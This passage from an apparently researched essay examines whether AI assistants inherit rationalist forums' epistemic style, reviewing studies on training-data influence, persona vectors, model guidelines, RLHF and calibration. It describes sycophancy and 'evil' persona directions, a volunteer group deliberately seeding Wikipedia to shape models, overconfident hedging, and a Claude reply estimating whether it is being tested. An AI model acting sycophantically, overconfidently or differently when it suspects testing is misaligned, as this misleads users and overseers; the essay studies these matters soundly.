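The studies described so far trained models on documents about AI and tested their choices about AI. A forum's epistemic style could pass into an assistant's ordinary answers only if training changed the assistant's behaviour on subjects that the text never mentions. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that training on very little text can have this effect.

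The researchers worked with ten downloadable models, from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, and six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. For each belief, they had GPT-4o write about 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, that rarely name the belief. They then fine-tuned a separate version of every model on each set of reactions, training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged.

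They then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each item describes a situation and offers six replies, one for each belief, so a model with no leaning would choose a given belief 16.7% of the time. The analysis covered only kinds of question left out of the training, such as how the speaker copes with a setback or explains why something happened. On these, the models chose the belief they had trained on 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect.

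In factual quizzes that offered "I don't know" as an option, models trained on the "incapable" reactions chose it more often than models trained on the "capable" ones, by 7 to 16 percentage points. When the researchers removed the option, both groups answered about the same number of questions correctly, so the gap did not come from a difference in knowledge. On questions that both could answer, the "incapable" models chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often. Training on text with no factual questions in it therefore changed how readily a model answered such questions instead of choosing "I don't know", which is part of an epistemic style.

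Other details make a strong effect from forum text less likely. The influence was greatest when the sentences were the model's own replies in a conversation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 points for those replies, 16.5 when the same sentences appeared as the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet. A LessWrong post in a pretraining corpus is more like Sam's thoughts than like the model's own replies. Mixing in reactions that expressed a different belief also weakened the effect more than mixing in neutral reactions did. A web corpus is an extreme case of such mixing, because each style appears alongside many others.

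When Wu and colleagues replaced the training prompt with an ordinary assistant prompt, or with none, the shift fell to between 44% and 88% of its original size. They also started from finished assistants and trained them on one belief at a time, which is closer to how a company gives a chatbot a character than to pretraining.

### A small group of Wikipedia editors

The closest published case to the claim about rationalists involves the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose group of volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to Wikipedia. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) reports that the group had made 125 tracked edits on 115 pages, many of them about restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. Gnauck belongs to the group, and Brazilek works for an organisation that tries to make AI systems more compassionate towards animals.

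The study estimates the influence of these edits in three ways. One method compares how training on a passage would change a model's parameters with how training on a question would change them, and treats a close match as a sign of influence. The researchers used it to rank 36 of the editors' passages on animal welfare and 36 other passages from the same articles for Llama 3.1 8B. For questions about animal welfare, the editors' passages filled 68% of the top five places, compared with 50% expected by chance. For other questions about the same companies and people, they filled 52%.

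For the second estimate, the team fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 118 of the edits and 118 random pieces of Wikipedia, then traced how much each document contributed to the model's predictions. In all five runs, the ten documents that most influenced its predictions on the animal-welfare questions were edits by the group. The most influential edits tended to contain specific facts with dates, such as a supermarket's promise to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027, while brief statements of a politician's position had little influence.

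Finally, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the edits and another on the random pieces. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On animal-welfare text, perplexity was 11.9 before this fine-tuning, 8.4 after fine-tuning on the edits, and 12.4 after fine-tuning on the random pieces.

Brazilek and colleagues conclude that the edits have already shaped the models that the public uses, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The control passages were about other subjects, so the experiments can't distinguish the influence of these volunteers from that of anyone else who writes about animal welfare. A model trained on text about cage-free eggs will get better at predicting such text. The researchers acknowledge that they measured prediction, not what a chatbot says in conversation.

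Their argument about scale has a similar weakness. They compare a frontier model's 15 trillion training tokens with roughly 1 trillion for the small model, a 15-fold difference. Developers often give Wikipedia about three times its natural weight and may run through it three times, so they divide 15 by 9 and get a dilution of only about 1.7. After further adjustments they settle on a factor of between two and five. But they measured the effect of the edits after fine-tuning on a set in which edits made up half of the documents, not after training on a trillion tokens that included them. The edits would be diluted far more than they estimate in going from that set to a real corpus.

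The case still shows that a few people can put their material into a source that developers favour, which counting a forum's own pages would miss. Rationalists who edit Wikipedia articles on probability or AI risk could have more influence per word there than on LessWrong, though nobody seems to have measured how much they have written for Wikipedia.

### Assertive and hedged text

Brazilek came to doubt one of those methods. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) report that differences in perplexity between their own training sets nearly vanished once they matched the vocabulary. The models had learned the words of animal welfare but not an attitude to it. Of the experiments in this literature, their new one comes closest to testing epistemic style, because it varies how certain the training text sounds.

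They wrote pairs of short passages on 100 topics, and the two passages in each pair differed in one of ten features. In a pair for hedging, one passage says there appears to be an animal possibly trapped in a ventilation shaft, and the other says there is an animal trapped there. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the 100 passages with a feature and, separately, on the 100 without it, and repeated this five times for each feature. They did the same with Mistral 7B, a larger model.

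The test gave each model two answers to each of 50 questions. One answer favoured animal welfare, and the other mentioned it but reached a different conclusion. The two answers used nearly the same vocabulary. The score is the average log-probability per token that a model gives the pro-welfare answer, minus the same figure for the other. Before fine-tuning, Llama scored 0.774 and gave the pro-welfare answer the higher average on 48 of the 50 questions.

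Llama scored 0.142 lower after training on hedged passages than after training on unhedged ones. For a second feature, certainty, it scored 0.192 higher after training on passages with assertive phrases such as "conclusively confirmed" than after training on passages with tentative ones such as "preliminary". In Mistral, the effect of hedging was smaller but still clear, at 0.095, while the effect of certainty was close to zero, at 0.013. First-person writing made no difference to either model.

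If this holds more widely, a forum that hedges may pass on its opinions less effectively per word than a confident one. The rationalist habit of hedging would then hinder the spread of rationalist conclusions. I would not rely on this inference, because the passages are only about 140 characters long and none contains a numerical probability. The two sets of assertive passages, which should have had similar effects, also left Llama on opposite sides of its starting point, at 0.805 and 0.688. The choice of passages evidently mattered about as much as the feature under study.

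The study also measures only the model's stance on animals. Brazilek and Dunn did not check whether a model trained on hedged text hedges more itself, and the inheritance claim depends on that.

### Traits inside the model

Researchers can also look for a trait in a model's internal activity and see when it appears during training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* with OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published copies from many points in its training. They prompted each copy to write as a character with some trait, such as cruelty, and then as a character with the opposite trait. They averaged the model's internal activity in each case and subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction called a persona vector. Adding this vector to the model's activity while it writes makes the trait stronger.

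Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest directions could steer the finished assistant, although they kept changing during training and only loosely resembled their final form. This fits the persona selection model, since the directions exist long before post-training begins. The team found broadly the same pattern in a second model, Apertus-8B.

The four traits were evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. The first stage of post-training, on example conversations, suppressed only impoliteness, which is the closest of the four to a manner of writing. Evil and sycophancy declined at the next stage, when the model trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not study the habit of stating probabilities, though it is reasonable to expect that example conversations would affect it too. Their method also can't identify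 which documents a direction came from. It could find a "rationalist" direction in a model, but a model that had learned the style from statisticians might have one just like it.

Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, varied the source of the text by continuing the pretraining of Llama-3-8B on eleven mixtures, each drawn from one or more collections such as legal opinions, biomedical papers and old novels. Two of the mixtures included Hacker News, whose readership presumably overlaps with LessWrong's. On a personality questionnaire, the model trained on Hacker News and the code site GitHub scored lower than the original model for extraversion (2.91 versus 3.33) and openness (2.93 versus 3.13).

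These changes are modest, and Hacker News always appeared alongside other sources, so its contribution can't be determined. The researchers attribute the differences between their models to features of the text such as sentence length and the number of commands, but with eleven models and many features, some plausible pattern is almost certain to appear by chance. They scored multiple-choice answers and did not examine how the models write.

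### The experiment nobody has run

All these studies vary what the training text is about, who seems to be speaking or how firmly it makes its points, and then measure choices, beliefs or personality scores. None adds or removes a community's writing and then counts the percentages, priors and statements of confidence in a model's answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) does try to change how models express uncertainty, but it uses rewards and an editing step in which a model rewrites answers so that the wording of each sentence matches a given level of confidence. This shows that a developer could produce such a style without any forum text, but it leaves open whether forum text can produce it too.

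Researchers could afford to test this directly with three copies of one pretrained model. The first copy would get a midtraining mix that includes LessWrong posts. The second would get the same posts after a language model had rewritten them in newspaper style, keeping the arguments and conclusions but changing "70%" to "probably". The third would get neither version. All three would then go through the same post-training and answer open questions about AI, medicine and politics. Differences between the first and second copies would come from style, and differences between the second and third would come mostly from content.

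LessWrong holds about 200 million tokens, compared with the 340 million that OpenAI used and the 500 million in the late insertions of *Alignment Pretraining*. If a developer put the whole forum into midtraining, the amount of text would therefore be of the same order as the amounts that changed the behaviour of base models, although only part of the forum is about AI. In ordinary pretraining, the forum would be a tiny share of the text. It would have to appear about 750 times to make up 1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, which is the share that the synthetic documents had.

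## What developers' instructions and human raters add

A developer who wants an assistant to be careful about its confidence can write that into its guidelines or reward it in post-training. Either could produce part of the rationalist style even if the model had never been trained on forum posts. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, publish documents that describe how they want their assistants to behave, so anyone can compare these with how forum members write.

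### What the guidelines ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) instructs the assistant to mention doubt whenever this would, or should, change what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could have serious consequences. It ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

A LessWrong moderator would probably agree with all of that, but not with the next instruction, which is to express doubt in conversational phrases such as "I think" or "It might be". The assistant should "avoid quantifying its uncertainty (e.g., using percentages or confidence intervals)" unless the user or developer explicitly asks. LessWrong's guide for newcomers recommends quantifying uncertainty.

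If ChatGPT gives percentages about AI risk unprompted, it does so despite its written guidelines, and something else must be the cause. If it rarely does, its base model might still have the habit, because training on the guidelines could have suppressed it in ChatGPT. The rule also has OpenAI's lowest level of authority, so context alone can override it, and a user who writes in percentages may get percentages back.

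OpenAI revised the document in August 2026. The summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists changes about teenagers, false premises, and the assistant's capabilities and limits, but doesn't mention the rule about percentages.

How often the models follow that rule is unclear. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the document, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Overall compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. But the test averages fewer than three prompts per clause, and Guo and Wolfe give no separate compliance figure for expressing uncertainty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists the calibrated expression of uncertainty among the behaviours that often need their own training techniques, and acknowledges that training sometimes teaches a model behaviour that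 conflicts with the guidelines.

Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution, which it rewrote in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the 2023 version was a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In the new version, Anthropic gives its reasons for each request. It sets high standards of honesty and asks Claude to be calibrated about its own confidence. That last request doesn't require numbers, because an assistant can meet it by saying "probably" at the right times.

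OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for human readers, while Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude and uses it at several stages of training. Claude generates training data from it, including conversations, model replies and rankings of possible replies. The constitution is therefore training text as well as instructions, and Claude could pick up its style along with its content. Anthropic describes the document as "no doubt flawed in many ways", expects to make mistakes, and says it is unsure whether Claude has any kind of consciousness. These admissions resemble the "epistemic status" notes on LessWrong, though many philosophers write this way too.

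### Influence through staff

A community can also influence a model through the people who write the model's guidelines. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) announced that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist projects, for a job at Anthropic, where he would help design "Claude's character/constitution/spec". He had spent almost seven years on a team, which he eventually led, that studied when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. Several of the reports he lists as the team's work appeared on LessWrong.

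Carlsmith recalls that the team wanted even readers who didn't trust its staff to be able to follow the reasoning in its write-ups and either accept it or say where it went wrong. Someone who for years held this ideal of how to justify a belief might well want Claude to share it. The career move and the job description are on record, but any effect on how often Claude hedges or gives a number is an inference.

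Other people shaped these documents too. Anthropic asked experts in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields to comment on the constitution. At OpenAI, dozens of people have written parts of the Model Spec, and any employee can propose a change.

AI safety research has influenced the constitution's priorities more visibly than its style. Anthropic asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight of AI over its other ethical values, in case training has given it bad values that nobody has noticed. Members of the rationalist forums have discussed the danger of people losing control of AI systems for years. An assistant could learn this priority without learning to state probabilities.

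The computer scientist Ben Recht makes a much stronger claim in *The Rationality of the Language Machines*, a blog post from May 2026. He writes that the "rationalist weirdos" who run Anthropic demanded that Claude learn to "recite back summaries of dogma" from LessWrong's comments. He offers no evidence for this, and the remark is an aside in a post about whether chatbots are rational in the mathematical sense. Even if Claude can recite LessWrong's arguments, that wouldn't show that anyone demanded it, because a model could learn them just from training on the open web.

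### Base models and assistants

Several studies have found that assistants write differently from their base models, at least in grammar and vocabulary. If assistants got their style directly from the corpus, the two should write in much the same way.

Reinhart and colleagues gave models 500 words of a human text, had them write the next 500, and counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features. The instruction-tuned models, which developers had post-trained to follow instructions, used present participial clauses (such as "making it easier to read" at the end of a sentence) two to five times as often as people did, according to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025). GPT-4o and its smaller version used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. Llama's base models came closer to human writing. Boggia (2026) notes in *Artificial Epanorthosis*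 that the gap between models and people persisted in larger models.

The design favors base models, since pretraining taught them to continue texts. But *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that base models came closest to the range of human writing, with Llama 3.1 best overall. It compared the base and tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and found that tuning had pushed fiction further from the human pattern but had mostly left informational writing where it was. Answers about AI risk are informational, so post-training may change their style less than the overall results suggest.

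Some of the difference between model and human writing exists before post-training. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which base models wrote less varied news than journalists did. It also compares older base models with newer tuned ones, and finds that people write with more variety than either. Because the models differ in age as well as tuning, this second comparison can't show how much of the difference between them came from tuning.

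Post-training can also remove a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared essays that the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B wrote on the same ten topics. The base version used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned version used none in 9,241. With so few dashes, the difference could be due to chance. If both versions used them equally often, all four would appear in the base version's essays about 5% of the time. The evidence is stronger for formatting marks, such as those for headings and bold text, which fell from 28 in the base version's essays to 5 in the tuned version's.

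Assistants from different companies also differ. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews imitating particular people, and each model's reviews still clustered separately. The companies presumably trained on much of the same web text, so some of these differences probably come from what each company added or did later.

Companies can change an assistant's manner quickly. OpenAI says a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", both of which affect how confident an answer sounds. Editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, requires no training, and OpenAI had used this method in January to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

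Any measurement of style therefore applies only to one version of an assistant. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the source of the "camaraderie" figure, from ChatGPT in February 2026. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) finds older assistants more formulaic than recent ones, though this is one reader's impression.

These studies weaken a simple version of the inheritance claim, that an assistant writes like whoever wrote the most text in its training data. They are much weaker evidence about epistemic style, because they count clauses and words rather than statements of confidence.

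### How ratings create a habit

Ratings can give an assistant a habit that no guideline mentions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, workers compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts these choices. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

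A slight preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose that two answers are equally good except that one contains a certain phrase, and raters choose that one 55% of the time. In the usual model of such choices, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If training reaches its mathematical optimum, then:

odds of the phrase after training = odds before × exp(score gap / β)

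Here β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so a phrase that appeared in 2% of answers now appears in 13%. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and real answers differ in many ways at once, so the numbers are only illustrative.

The formula shows that training text and raters are compatible explanations, because the raters multiply the rate produced by the text. The same raters would increase a phrase from 0.2% of answers to only 1.5%. If forum posts made a base model ten times as likely to state a probability about AI risk, most of that difference would remain after this kind of training, even if the raters had never seen a forum post.

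Raters can also make the phrase rarer. If they chose the answer containing it only 45% of the time, its rate would fall from 2% to about 0.3%. Boggia argues that raters tend to prefer answers that sound confident and committed. If that is right, ordinary ratings would make an assistant less like a LessWrong author, who hedges and admits mistakes.

Boggia's own measurements fit this only loosely. In speeches, Claude models used corrections of the form "not X, but Y" about twice as often as human speakers. In informal answers to questions, where people often correct themselves, the models used them about a fifth as often as people did. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons across the seven genres he tested, and he did not compare the models with their base versions.

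### The case of "delve"

The best-known example of raters' supposed influence is ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve". The word is much more common in African business English, particularly in Nigeria, than in British or American English. OpenAI outsourced some of its rating and example-writing to lower-paid English speakers, including some in Africa. The popular explanation is that these workers wrote or preferred answers in their own formal English, and the model learned it from them.

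The account is plausible but unconfirmed. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) examined several possible causes of the overuse of such words. According to Boggia's summary, it found no evidence that the model's architecture, its method of choosing the next word or its raw training text was responsible. Comparisons between models were consistent with a role for human feedback but inconclusive.

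Juzek and Ward also found signs that human evaluators treat "delve" differently from other overused words, and suggest this is because the public had become aware that ChatGPT overuses it. If evaluators already associated the word with ChatGPT, their reactions in 2024 don't show what raters liked before the public had heard of ChatGPT.

Their later study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), makes a stronger case that human feedback causes the overuse. It concludes that the overused words match the preferences of the workers who provide the feedback, and that the overuse is an accidental by-product. Many of these workers live in the Global South, so people there may now be influencing the language of products sold worldwide. The study supports the popular account's claim about raters, but gives less support to its claim about African English, since raters anywhere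 might like formal-sounding words. Companies keep details of their rating work secret, so outsiders can't check whether the words models overuse match the raters' dialects.

If the popular account of "delve" is right, a group whose writing made up little of the corpus changed the vocabulary of an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. Rationalists could in principle influence models the same way, but there seems to be no comparable evidence that many of them worked as raters. The "delve" case is also about word choice, so it is weak evidence about epistemic style.

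### Rewards for calibration

Developers can also directly train a model to state how confident it is. OpenAI taught GPT-3 to follow its answers with statements such as "90% confidence", according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI's GPT-3 learns to express calibrated uncertainty in natural language*, a machine-written summary of the research. These figures were well calibrated and remained moderately so when the questions changed.

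But developers can reward calibration without training a model to state probabilities. They can assign a probability to each way of speaking and apply the squared penalty described earlier. For example, a flat assertion might count as 95%, "I think" as 70% and "I don't know" as 50%.

| Answer | Counts as | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flat assertion, right | 95% | 0.0025 |
| "I think", right | 70% | 0.09 |
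| "I don't know" | 50% | 0.25 |
| "I think", wrong | 70% | 0.49 |
| Flat assertion, wrong | 95% | 0.9025 |

The penalties rank the five outcomes in the same order as the Model Spec does. With these penalties, a flat assertion scores better than "I think" only when the answer has more than an 82.5% chance of being right, the midpoint between 70% and 95%. A model trained this way would learn when to say "I think" without ever needing to state a percentage.

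So a reward for calibration explains a model's habit of giving numbers, but only if the developer scored numbers. OpenAI's guidelines make words the default, and a reward based on them would be more like the one in the table. The company leaves its training recipes out of the Model Spec, so we don't know whether it uses a similar reward.

### Separating the two routes

Researchers could measure what post-training contributes by giving one base model several kinds of post-training, and what pretraining contributes by giving several base models the same post-training. Giving each base model every kind of post-training would show how pretraining and post-training interact.

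In *Inside you are many wolves*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained two downloadable models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with every combination of two sets of human preferences and two training methods, giving eight versions. They then tested how each version balanced honesty against kindness. In the test, a speaker privately rates something like a friend's cake from one to five stars, then comments on it using phrases such as "terrible" or "not amazing". From the choice of phrases, the researchers estimated how much weight each version gave to being informative and to sparing the friend's feelings.

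The starting model seemed to matter more than the preferences or the training method, and the largest changes came in the first quarter of training. This fits the evidence that some effects of AI discourse in pretraining survive post-training. However, Murthy and colleagues started from models that Alibaba and Meta had already instruction-tuned. The differences between the two model families therefore partly reflect each company's post-training, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining text caused them.

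A version for the rationalist style would need two base models that differ only in whether their training text included the forums. Researchers would post-train two copies of each model, one in a way that favours stated probabilities and the other in a way that discourages them. If ratings multiply existing habits, as in the formula above, the odds of stating a probability should be higher for the model trained on the forums, by about the same factor in both cases. If post-training creates the habit from scratch, for instance through thousands of example answers that contain percentages, the two models should end up alike.

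The test would need many answers. If the two models at first gave percentages in 2% and 0.2% of their answers, training with raters who mildly disliked percentages would reduce those rates to about 0.3% and 0.03%. A researcher who read 200 answers from each model would probably see no percentages, and might wrongly conclude that the forum text had made no difference.

The base models would also have to be trained on text that chatbots did not write. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* suggests that davinci-002, one of OpenAI's oldest base models, did well in its tests partly because it was the last model not trained on text from earlier language models. A newer base model may have learned assistants' habits from the web, including habits that came from raters years before. Unless researchers use a corpus that ends before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, or remove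 chatbot text from a later one, they will attribute some effects of earlier post-training to pretraining.

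## Probabilities, hedges and Bayesian words in model output

Training text, written guidelines and raters could each push an assistant towards the rationalist style or away from it, so researchers have to look at what assistants write. They have studied hedges, phrases such as "probably" or "I think" that weaken a claim, in some detail, but have done much less on percentages that nobody requested. In most of the studies, researchers told the models to express doubt, to test whether they did it well. The results are therefore better evidence about what an assistant means by "likely" than about how often it would use the word unprompted.

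### Real and performed doubt

*Saying More Than They Know* compared 225 argumentative essays. Experts wrote 75 of them for outlets such as Aeon and the Guardian, and non-experts wrote another 75, all before ChatGPT's release. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the other 75 on the experts' topics.

The study separates two kinds of markers of doubt. Genuine markers, such as "may" and "some studies suggest", limit a claim or tie it to evidence. Performed markers sound uncertain but do neither. The table gives the number of markers per 100 sentences and the share of essays that ended with their question still open.

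| Essays by | Genuine markers | Performed markers | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 28 | 6 | 3% |
| Non-experts | 18 | 6 | 8% |
| Models | 24 | 11 | 24% |

The models expressed genuine doubt about as often as educated people do, but they made a show of doubt about twice as often. A vague closing line such as "this remains an open question" goes against rationalists' stated norms, since LessWrong advises newcomers in its guide to replace vague phrases with numbers.

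Unlike the human writers, the models were prompted to engage honestly with uncertainty. The study suggests that this raised their count of genuine markers and lowered their count of performed ones, but it could equally have raised both. A language model also did the labelling, and nobody checked its labels against human coders' labels.

### What models mean by "very likely"

People disagree about how probable a "likely" event is, but their average answers are fairly stable. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined published surveys into a table of 115 phrases, in which "very likely" means 85%. They then had GPT-4o answer questions and say in words how sure it was, and fitted a number to each phrase to best predict which answers were right. On a set of science questions, the fitted numbers were 35.5% for "very likely", 68% for "almost certain" (compared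 with 92% for people) and zero for "likely".

These figures describe the answers in which each phrase appeared, so they do not show that GPT-4o uses "very likely" to mean 35.5%. A model that mostly says "very likely" when a question is hard will often be wrong when it says it. Oddly, "can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all have exactly the same value, and every value the paper lists for GPT-4o is a multiple of 1/31, as ranks in a list of 32 would be if scaled from 0 to 1. It seems safer to read the values as a rough ordering than as probabilities.

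When researchers ask models directly what probability phrases mean, the answers are close to people's. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give each of eleven phrases a number from 0 to 100, ten times per phrase, and compared the averages with a benchmark that combines 20 studies of people. The models put the phrases in the same order as people do but tended to give slightly higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for models and 37 for people.

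If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, the numbers assigned to them would add up to 100. People's averages add up to 85 and the models' to about 96. For "probable" and "improbable", the sums are 84 and 91. Models therefore treat these words a little more like probabilities than people do, as one would expect if they had learned from writers who convert words into numbers. But the prompt had already defined the scale, with 50 as a coin flip, and this could have produced the same result.

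Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested the opposite direction, from numbers to words. They gave nine models 100 simulated estimates of the chance of an event, such as a flood, and had them choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was. The models also chose one of seven phrases for how uncertain the estimate was, which depends on how widely the 100 numbers spread. A score of 1 meant a model used every phrase and always kept them in the right order.

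GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and its phrases were on average within 8 percentage points of the values experts assign to them. The next best model scored 0.78. On uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. The models picked middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the spread. With a different measure of spread, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, so the choice of measure explains part of the low score, but GPT-5.4 was still much worse at describing uncertainty than likelihood.

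### Whether hedges track confidence

On the forums, a hedge should tell the reader how confident the writer is. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models' hedges do this, without assuming that models use hedges as people do. If a model said "perhaps" whenever it was 90% sure, for example, a reader who knew this could still learn something about its confidence from the word.

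To estimate how confident a model was in a sentence, the researchers had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If two out of ten did, the model's confidence in the sentence was 80%. For each hedge, they averaged the confidence scores of the sentences containing it. They tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions and told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain.

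Within one set of questions, the average confidence for a hedge predicted the model's confidence in new sentences to within 8 to 16 percentage points. On a different set, the error was 12 to 29 points. The averages for different hedges were also close together, so a reader would learn little from which hedge a model used.

Most models seemed to rank their hedges consistently across sets of questions. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between rankings was 0.88, but it fell to 0.27 when the researchers excluded "no hedge", which they had counted as one of the phrases. A reader could therefore learn more from whether a model hedged than from which hedge it used. Most of these models' hedges can't express a distinction as fine as a forum member's move from 60% to 70%.

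Other research finds that models hedge too little. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models answered decisively and used few hedges, and a 2023 study in which models reported an average of 94% confidence in their explanations, whether or not the explanations were good. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from text how people express confidence but not how often they are right, which could explain such results. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, since developers can train a model on whether its own answers were correct, but it may well describe what models learn from pretraining alone.

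Overconfidence counts against the claim that models have inherited the rationalist style, because calibration is the part of that style rationalists care about most. But it doesn't refute the claim, since a model could learn the forum's way of stating confidence, and put everything at 94%, without learning to be right that often.

### Model advice beside a subreddit

Unlike these studies, *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compares models with a particular online community, r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where people describe their relationships and strangers advise them. It compares the top-voted comment on each of 11,565 posts with replies from four inexpensive models, one each from Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The models received only the text of the post, with no mention of Reddit.

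The models used terms such as "red flags" about as often as the commenters did, but gave verdicts much less readily. On a measure of confident wording, the comments scored 0.42 and the models between 0.15 and 0.28. On a measure of how far the advice leaned towards leaving, the comments scored 0.58 and the models between 0.20 and 0.40. On 153 posts where at least 70% of commenters used the language of leaving, the top comments scored 0.87 and the best model 0.57. The gap was widest where the commenters agreed most, so unclear cases alone don't explain it.

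Models hedge too little when researchers compare their words with an answer key, but too much when they compare them with Reddit. These findings are compatible because quiz questions have right answers, while nobody can check whether a stranger should leave a partner, and developers have good reasons to make an assistant cautious about advising it. Reddit's voters also reward bluntness, so the top comment is an extreme standard. A claim that models hedge "too much" or "too little" needs a baseline, as does a claim that a community is overrepresented.

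On 500 of the posts, van Nuenen told the models to respond as a commenter on the subreddit would. This closed 48% of the gap in hedging and 38% of the gap in advice to leave. But commenters also often tell people outright that they are allowed to act, and the gap on this measure grew by 77%. The models varied widely. DeepSeek's model produced replies such as "DUMP HER", while OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging. Models can therefore adopt some of a community's verdicts on request, but they do not do so by default, and they still differ from the community when asked.

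The same comparison would work for LessWrong. Researchers could ask assistants the same open questions about AI twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to write as a LessWrong commenter. If the plain answers already had the forum's style, the instruction should change them very little. If the instruction raised the share of answers with an explicit probability from, say, 2% to 60%, the assistant would be able to write in that style but usually wouldn't.

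Such a test would still need real forum posts for comparison, because a model's imitation of a community can be wrong in detail. In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) had two Gemini models write comments on 2,166 news articles about COVID-19 that members of 207 subreddits had discussed in 2020. Naming the subreddit in the prompt helped the models reproduce each community's overall mix of attitudes, but hardly improved their predictions of its reaction to a given article. With the name, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of matching the community's general attitude to an article rose from 59% to 63%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 63% to 62%.

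The benefit was also uneven. With the name, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the tone of the real comments better for 95 subreddits and worse for 75. Without the name, more than a third of both models' comments were sarcastic, compared with 22% of the real ones. A researcher who used a model's imitation of a LessWrong post as the standard might likewise be measuring an exaggerated version of the community's style.

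### How to count Bayesian words

No published count seems to compare how often Bayesian vocabulary or unrequested percentages appear in model answers and in forum text. Striking examples circulate instead, often produced by leading questions. In the LessWrong post *an anthropic model attempts to reason anthropically*, a user asks Claude Opus 4.7 whether their conversation is a test. Claude answers "Roughly 30–40%", starts from a prior of 5–10% and lists what moved it upward. In odds terms, this update implies evidence six to eight times as likely in a test as in ordinary use. The reply is strongly rationalist in style, but the user had asked for a credence broken down into priors and likelihoods.

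Counting words also wouldn't show whether models reason in a Bayesian way. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues measured how the probabilities that models assign to pieces of text change when evidence appears in the prompt. The changes followed Bayes' rule more closely in larger and more capable models.

A word-rate test would start with a list of expressions such as "my prior", "update towards" and "credence", leaving out ordinary phrases such as "prior to". Researchers would count the listed expressions in model answers to open questions, in forum posts and in general web text on the same subjects. In an invented example, they might find 12 uses per million words on the general web, 60 in model answers and 300 on the forum.

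Word rates differ by large factors, so it makes sense to compare ratios. The models' rate is five times the web's, and the forum's is five times the models'. The models' position between the two, on a scale where the web is 0 and the forum is 1, is:

ln(60/12) / ln(300/12) = 0.5

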